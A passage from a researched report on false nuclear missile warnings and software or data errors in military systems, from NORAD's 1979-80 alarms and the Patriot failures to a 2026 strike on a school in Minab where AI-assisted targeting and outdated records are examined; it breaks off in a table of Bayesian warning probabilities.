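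When a signal looked unusual, duty officers held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the President. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, counted how often each took place:

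| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore met about a possible threat roughly every five days in 1979, and every two or three days in early 1980. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other heat sources that looked similar. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that computers and communication equipment also produced false information, perhaps two or three times a year. NORAD had kept no record of these faults before June 1980.

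Two of the four threat assessment conferences were triggered by real objects. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible paths of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a falling rocket body as a missile.

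William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, listened to the October conference by telephone. He described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979); the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan. The radar indicated "with high confidence" that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called a higher conference with Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

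The declassified files describe six occasions in the eighteen months when test data or a hardware fault put false missile data into the warning network. Two of these, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, led to threat assessment conferences. Sensor detections led to 147 display conferences on possible threats but only two threat assessment conferences. The comparison is rough, because the files probably omit many small computer faults. But it suggests that a fault in the data system, though rare, was more likely than an odd sensor reading to alarm senior officers.

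### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack that looked realistic because it came from a simulation of a Soviet attack. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that obtains government files, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

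Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the failure to President Carter in a report that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. By Brown's account, the threat assessment conference took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data lasted three minutes, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way.

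In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Carter was not on board. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had received orders for a higher alert. Brown's version is probably better informed, because he wrote within two weeks of the false alarm and had the commands' own reports, but he also had reason to reassure the President.

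Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with attack-simulation software, and the simulated data passed into the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. After months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

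NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer system for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Pentagon prohibited staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. It also paid $16 million for a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which began operating in September 1980.

Before the centre opened, test data entered the live system twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a simulation on 5 March at a new coastal radar, whose computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly, and the station transmitted test data as real. NORAD had told all participants about that test 72 hours in advance, and a general was supervising, so the staff recognised the error immediately. The Joint Staff's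 memo attributes the error to the operator in Australia, but a memo written the same day by the Pentagon's research chief attributes it to a wrong order from Buckley in Colorado.

Within a week of the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had informed America's top leaders at the time especially worried him. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to the American mission at NATO, took the complaint as a hint that Washington had poor control of its forces. The eventual American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He wrote privately that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that his colleagues' complacency disturbed him.

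### June 1980, minute by minute

NORAD sent a continuous message to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A device called a communications multiplexer assembled it after the main computers had finished their analysis. When an integrated circuit in the multiplexer failed, 2s began to replace some of the zeros at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed no attack, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending.

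The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. No one alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted half an hour. The timeline below combines three sources: Hart and Goldwater's report; the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June; and *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a chronology by Budura, a NORAD officer. Times are Eastern Daylight Time, and the sources differ by a minute or so.

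| Time, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| 2:29 | With SAC's display clear again, crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
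| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference; soon the display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of them already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the meeting to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
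| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The emergency command post near Washington taxied into position for take-off and waited, according to a fact sheet that Carter read and Brzezinski (1980) passed on to the Pentagon. Carter wanted to know what had triggered the display. Brzezinski answered in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that the Pentagon did not yet know.

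To investigate the error of 3 June, NORAD put its computers back into that day's configuration and added software meant to catch the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the new software missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon convened a display conference two minutes after the first false numbers appeared, which lasted two minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

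In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's General Accounting Office counted the 6 June incident as a fifth threat assessment conference, almost certainly by mistake. Brown's memo and Budura's chronology mention only a display conference, and Odom reported on 6 June, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the incident had stayed below the threat assessment level.

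The diagnosis is also less certain than most accounts suggest. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Random 2s would explain displays of 200 or 2,020 missiles, but not obviously the 9,000 shown on 28 May or the 6 shown on 6 June.

The June timeline may explain a famous story about November 1979. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later led the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. According to WTXL, a Florida television station, Brzezinski told Politico in 2013 that the first call was about 200 missiles and came on 19 November.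 Yet the New York Times reported in 1979 that officials had not thought the warning urgent enough to notify anyone senior.

Later reconstructions put the November 1979 alarm at 8:50 in the morning, which does not fit a call at three. The hour and the numbers are much closer to those of 3 June 1980, and the National Security Archive quotes Odom as saying of that night's conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". But Gates ended the story with someone putting exercise tapes into the computer, which happened in 1979. He and Brzezinski probably combined their memories of the two alarms.

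### What gave the error away, and what NORAD changed

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had recognised the June data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- The command posts were seeing different numbers.

Staff could not have counted on all three in the other incidents. In November 1979 the simulation followed the pattern of a real attack and appeared on screens at several command posts at once, so staff had to rely mainly on the sensors. In October 1979 a sensor produced the false report, and the duty officer needed a second radar to contradict it. Direct lines from the sensors to SAC and the Pentagon were therefore the most useful protection against an error in NORAD's computers. This protection was incomplete for intercontinental missiles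 because the northern radars reported only to NORAD.

Hart and Goldwater describe four main changes after June:

- New programs followed each outgoing message through its preparation, to ensure that what NORAD transmitted matched what had gone in.
- A new display let NORAD's staff see what the other command posts were receiving.
- The line-check message got a format of its own, without missile numbers, and a real warning message now set off an alert at NORAD.
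- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

The change at SAC was the broadest because it would help with a false display from almost any cause inside NORAD. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that one could quickly tell the others to disregard a false display. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a leading authority on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but no longer triggered alert measures.

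The auditors put more blame on the design than on the failed circuit, whose price of 46 cents drew much of the publicity, because NORAD had too few software checks on the warnings it sent out. The circuit was part of a network of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, which the Air Force had been developing for over a decade under divided management. Hart and Goldwater thought slow purchasing rules guaranteed obsolete equipment and wanted exemptions from the rules, but the auditors found no link between the rules and the false warnings.

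### How dangerous were the American alarms?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in June 1980. Trained people had judged the data at every step, and only they could order a response. Starting the bombers' engines improved their chances of escaping an attack, but sending them on nuclear missions would have taken many more decisions by senior leaders. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) likewise compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

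The General Accounting Office wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". This is compatible with the senators' verdict, since a crisis can stop short of war. But the auditors made the remark in passing, in a report about buying computers, and offered no evidence for it. The best support is that Brezhnev had protested in 1979, and that in June 1980 both the Soviet foreign minister and the ambassador in Washington raised the new alarms with American officials.

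The way his staff handled the alarm of November 1979 reassured Brown. On 7 June 1980 he told Carter that the new alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was very serious. He consistently trusted the people more than the machines. Later that month, in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), he suggested answers for public use, including that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. But a handful of alarms, all in peacetime, were not enough evidence to rule out that possibility.

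The timeline supports a more worrying interpretation, that checklists kept the alert going after officers had stopped believing the display. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was convinced during the display conference on 3 June that the data were wrong. Yet ten minutes after convening that conference, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. The senators say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher conference had its own procedures, which led a command aircraft to take off in the Pacific eleven minutes after NORAD had called the data false. On 6 June the staff already knew that the system was producing imaginary missiles, but SAC still started its engines and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

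This differs from automation bias, in which people trust a machine over contrary evidence, because the officers distrusted the machine but carried out the procedures anyway.

SAC could defend its low threshold because a missile from a submarine might reach a bomber base within minutes, while starting engines unnecessarily did little harm and was easy to reverse. That defence is weaker if the other side can see the preparations. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert with one of their own, an official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Scott Sagan, whose theory of organisational accidents draws on these cases, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a severe political crisis.

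Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. An intruder who could insert false missile data might therefore use it to discredit the warning system, without wanting to provoke a launch.

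In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom told Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs and SAC should not be the only ones to review the failures, and proposed an outside commission. He also wanted command links that could survive a very large attack, so that the President could respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### The Soviet satellite warning of September 1983

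Soviet satellites produced the best-known false warning of the Cold War on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a warning centre south of Moscow when the new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He reported the warnings as a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. Retired officers later said the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

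Almost all of this account comes from recollection. Yuri Votintsev, a general who had commanded Soviet missile defence, described the incident in the 1990s, and Petrov gave many interviews before his death in 2017. Russia has not published the duty log, the satellite data or the findings of an inquiry, so outsiders can't check the sequence of events as they can for June 1980.

Accounts differ on whether Petrov alone prevented a Soviet nuclear strike. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he defied military protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching nuclear missiles. But Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that the computers had already alerted the General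 Staff automatically, before he could judge whether the launches were real. If that is right, he was not the only safeguard against a nuclear strike. He correctly advised his superiors that the alarm was false, and they could also have waited a few minutes for ground radars to confirm or contradict the satellites. No public document shows what they would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

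Petrov said he doubted the warning because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and because he did not trust the new system. The radars had detected nothing, but early in a real attack the missiles would still have been below the horizon. He therefore relied on the implausible attack pattern more than the Americans had in 1979. A false warning of several hundred missiles might have been harder for him to dismiss.

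The political background is much better documented. In a 1981 speech from Soviet files published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983 he was leading the country, and Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner. An American intelligence review, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year. The Petrov case is therefore one example of an officer rejecting a false warning when tension was high. None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 tested this to the same degree.

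### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected it correctly, but its early flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

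The launch, the notice and Yeltsin's statement are on public record. Accounts of what happened inside the Russian command rely mostly on later interviews, including those in Hoffman's 1998 Washington Post article "Cold War Doctrines Refuse to Die". Some specialists doubt that Russian leaders came close to deciding to launch, and suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode when he was under pressure over the war in Chechnya. Opening the briefcase would have connected him to his advisers and the warning data, which falls far short of ordering an attack.

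The radar detected the rocket correctly, so a more accurate radar would not have prevented the alarm. The operators needed information that another part of their government already had. NORAD's staff were in a similar position in March 1980, when they tracked real Soviet missiles and had to work out where the missiles were going.

### Gaps in the record

Every case here ended without a nuclear launch, because few people would have survived to study a false warning that started a nuclear war. These cases can show how equipment failed and how officers found the error, but not how often a false warning would end well. It is also hard to measure from outside how much luck and skill they involved.

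Even the American record has gaps. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the Pentagon declassified Brown's memo decades later. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report on the repairs, came out only in January 2025, after an appeal, and officials still withheld part of it. In his memo, Brown had told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but must make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The senators' count also leaves out serious conferences held before the period it covers. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes a threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978 that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer mistake in a radar system.

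The cluster of computer faults in early 1980 may partly reflect closer attention after the November alarm. It may also reflect the equipment then in use, which NORAD planned to replace by 1988, so the rates from those eighteen months can't simply be applied to current systems. There are no comparable records of false warnings for China, India, Pakistan and the other nuclear states, so outsiders can't tell whether their systems have produced few or their governments have kept them secret.

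## Data and software errors in other crisis and combat systems

None of the known false missile warnings led to a launch, so they can't show how an error gets past every check and ends in the use of a weapon. Errors in other systems have killed people, and investigators have traced several of these fatal errors to a rounded number, a wrong label or an old database entry. Some of these systems were purely conventional, but their operators often had little time, and many knew only what a computer showed them.

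### A rounding error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged it did not fire. The GAO, Congress's auditor, checked the Army's explanation against the battery's code and published the result in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

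When the radar first detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the echoes from a small region, called the range gate, around that point. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and never ends, but the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. Keeping 23 binary places, with one bit for the sign, reproduces the auditors' figures:

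- The stored value is about 0.0999999046, which is too small by 0.0000000954.
- In 100 hours the clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- The accumulated error is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.343 seconds.
- At 2,000 metres per second, a missile travels about 687 metres in that time.

The last step uses the speed implied by GAO's distances. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the error about 575 metres. Either error was far too large for the Patriot to track its target. Officials said it lost the target once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, or 137 metres, which took about 20 hours.

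The prediction depends on the time between two clock readings, so an error in every reading should mostly cancel out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that it did not cancel because programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the code. The computer was therefore subtracting a rounded time from a more accurate one.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office in charge of Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours of operation. American commanders had collected no such data because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. Nobody used the Israeli figures to work out when a battery would stop tracking Scuds, because officials assumed that no crew would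 run one for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Switching a battery off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours at the time of the attack.

A correct range gate would not have guaranteed an interception, since experts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots stopped in that war. But the fault made the software drop the missile, so the crew saw nothing odd to question. The Space Force's filter for satellite tracks could hide a real missile in the same way.

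### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). US Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers a radar's query with a friendly code. It found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. A British board of inquiry also faulted the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which covered types from all over the world when they could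 have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The board also found that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms and that much of the battery's communication equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that the transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. But the board partly blamed the Patriot's operating philosophy. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

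That is roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would classify about 99.98 percent of the aircraft correctly. But it would also report as many false missiles as real ones, so a crew that trusted every "missile" label would be wrong half the time. The imbalance is more extreme in nuclear warning, where there have been many launches and false tracks but no attack.

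A person could have allowed for this without a better radar, because the coalition controlled the sky and almost any aircraft in it was American or British. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The drawback is that slower crews might have missed some of the missiles. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

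### The KGB's model of the East-West balance

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had years to examine the computer model it used to warn of an American surprise attack. Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the same review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that described relations in 1983 as possibly on a hair trigger. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the review at the National Security Archive after it was declassified.

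VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", was a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using in 1979. It held more than 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning agency contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. Such figures matter in a long industrial war but are much less useful for judging whether a nuclear first strike would succeed.

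The software combined everything into one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

| Index | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB sent monthly reports based on the model to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership. If the index fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The American review also includes a report that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks.

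The evidence that VRYAN was an aid to deciding when to launch a nuclear war is weaker than Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* suggests. The American reviewers found no sign that the model was part of any military operational plan, or that the Politburo had prepared for a particular result. They could not tell how far it influenced leaders, but they suspected that a single, apparently scientific number appealed to the Politburo, whose members were nearly all trained as engineers.

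The model's main weakness was its premise that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. Because KGB analysts assumed this, they treated a measure of relative strength as a measure of danger. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore bring the model closer to warning of an attack even if nothing had changed in Washington.

The way the KGB collected data probably made this worse. In 1981 Andropov, then the KGB's head, told his officers to watch for a nuclear strike. Stations abroad then received orders to gather information for VRYAN, a campaign usually called Operation RYAN or RYaN. The orders covered the airfields that served the American president's airborne command post, the work of the National Security Council, and the movement of money and gold on Wall Street. They also covered sales of jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people might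 move their valuables before a war. Some officers reportedly thought Andropov's short deadlines had led to badly conceived requirements.

The published requirements cover plans and preparations for war, but not evidence that the United States had no such plans. Suppose a station watched for 300 signs, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month. It would find about 15 every month even in peacetime, and a headquarters that received only the positive results would get warnings constantly. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming information they did not believe because Moscow had asked for it.

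The American reviewers do not say outright that these orders biased the model, and no outsider has seen its code or data. The whole alert may also have been propaganda, as some Western observers thought at the time, though a CIA study (1997) concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth.

### Mistakes in drills and maintenance

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that "this is not a drill". That April, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the American alert system, reported that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recording that imitated a call from US Pacific Command. The recording contained the word "exercise" several times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal said he had heard only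 that sentence and believed the attack was real.

He chose the live alert from a menu that also offered the test version, then clicked yes on a confirmation prompt. Such a prompt can catch a misclick, but it can't help someone who has misunderstood the situation. The agency did not require a second person to approve the alert, and it had no correction ready to send. The governor knew within about two minutes that the alert was false, but phones did not receive a correction for 38 minutes.

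On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles, a ninth of the American land-based missile force, for up to an hour. Five underground launch centres shared responsibility for the missiles, and their computers took turns checking each one. Marc Ambinder reported in The Atlantic that one centre's computer had started sending its queries out of turn, and the missiles replied with error codes. As the errors spread, the crews disconnected all five centres and then restarted four.

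Eric Schlosser, who has written a history of American nuclear accidents, attributes the fault to a badly installed circuit card. The squadron had five launch centres in case some failed, but this one card disabled all five for a time, which is a common-cause failure. The Air Force said it could still have sent the launch command from an aircraft. The fault affected the "always" half of the always/never standard, and there is no evidence that it brought any missile closer to launch.

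On 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. It flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu without killing anyone. Two days later, India acknowledged the launch and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. The air force later stated in court papers that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged into a junction box. India has not published the full inquiry.

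Pakistani radar operators tracked the missile correctly, but they could not tell from its track that it was unarmed or had been launched by accident. India did not warn them while the missile was in flight. Pakistan responded with diplomatic protests, but the accident involved a single missile and happened in peacetime. The same accident during the fighting between the two countries in 2019 would have been harder to dismiss.

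### Old target data in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, though state media had earlier reported higher figures.

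The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separated the school from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Early findings from a Pentagon inquiry suggested that the United States was responsible for the bombing and that outdated data played a part. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

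Later reports suggest that the United States already had the correct information, or at least a reason to look for it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier and wrote a note, but others missed it and the relevant computer systems were not connected. CNN's sources also blame senior commanders. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts may be true, but better links between databases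 would address only the first problem, because commanders could still override warnings.

The Pentagon used AI in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, and together they suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest, and that investigators had examined whether AI or other software was to blame.

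Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame the people responsible for gathering intelligence and building target lists before a war. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, assigns the software a larger role but also traces the basic problem to a record that nobody had adequately updated. The two accounts agree more than their headlines suggest. Software that processes old records quickly can pass on a human error, and a list of 1,000 targets in a day leaves little time to recheck each one.

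No public evidence shows whether Maven or Claude proposed or ranked the school's site, or whether the person who approved the strike saw the warnings about old data. Most of the reporting relies on anonymous sources. An investigator submitted a report in April, but Central Command had not released it by July. That month, CNN found that the Pentagon had not ordered the usual final review of the intelligence. An American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Until the findings are public, it is fair to say that AI helped run the campaign and that old data contributed to the strike, but not that AI caused the strike.

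Old data have already led the United States to attack a nuclear power's property. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its previous address. Many people in China refused to believe it was an accident.

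### What tests could catch, and what needed doubt

The table gives a judgement on each case, with hindsight that the people involved did not have.

| Case | A test or check that could have caught the error | Who could have stopped it by asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Running a battery for several days | Engineers, by asking how long crews ran their batteries |
| Patriot, 2003 | A trial with heavy friendly air traffic | The crews, with more time and better links |
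| KGB model | None for its main prediction | Analysts and leaders who doubted its premise |
| Hawaii, 2018 | A rehearsal of the drill and the correction | A second person at the alert terminal |
| Missile outage, 2010 | An inspection of the circuit card, and a trial with one faulty centre | The crews, who did disconnect the faulty centre |
| India, 2022 | A lock that prevents launch during maintenance | Anyone in the crew who noticed the connectors |
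| Minab, 2026 | A comparison of old records with recent images | Commanders who received the warnings |

The Dhahran fault was the easiest to find by testing, but the Army ran an endurance test only after the war. The Patriot's designers had expected a battery to spend just a few hours in one place, defending Europe against Soviet aircraft, so the Army had not tested it for longer runs. In a wider review of military software in the early 1990s, GAO found that some programs had been tested against inaccurate models and that developers had sometimes skipped tests of the whole system. One of the projects it criticised was the upgrade of NORAD's warning centre at Cheyenne Mountain, which was running eight years late.

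Testing was least useful for the KGB model, because analysts could check its arithmetic but had no American first strike to compare its index with. Missile-warning software has the same problem.

Doubting a computer's output helps only if people can check it against something else. In June 1980 officers at the Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's false numbers with data that came directly from the sensors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the system's label for the aircraft, a poor link to its headquarters and a minute to decide. The commanders in the Iran campaign, if CNN's sources are right, had explicit warnings but went ahead because checking would have slowed them down. A system could block approval of a target until someone had rechecked it, though in nuclear command such a block would have to meet both halves of the always/never standard.

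## Estimates of the chance that a false warning leads to a launch

An officer who sees a missile warning has to judge how likely it is to be real. That depends on how good the sensors are, but also on how likely an attack was before the warning appeared. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

chance that a warning is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack in a given hour, before anyone sees a warning. The chance that the sensor detects an attack is d, and the chance of a false warning in an hour without an attack is f.

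The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives one false warning a year, which makes f about 1.1 in 10,000. A second, independent sensor also detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false warnings.

| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Warning from one sensor is real | Warning from two independent sensors is real | Warning on two displays fed by one corrupted processor is real |
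|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 90% | 1% |
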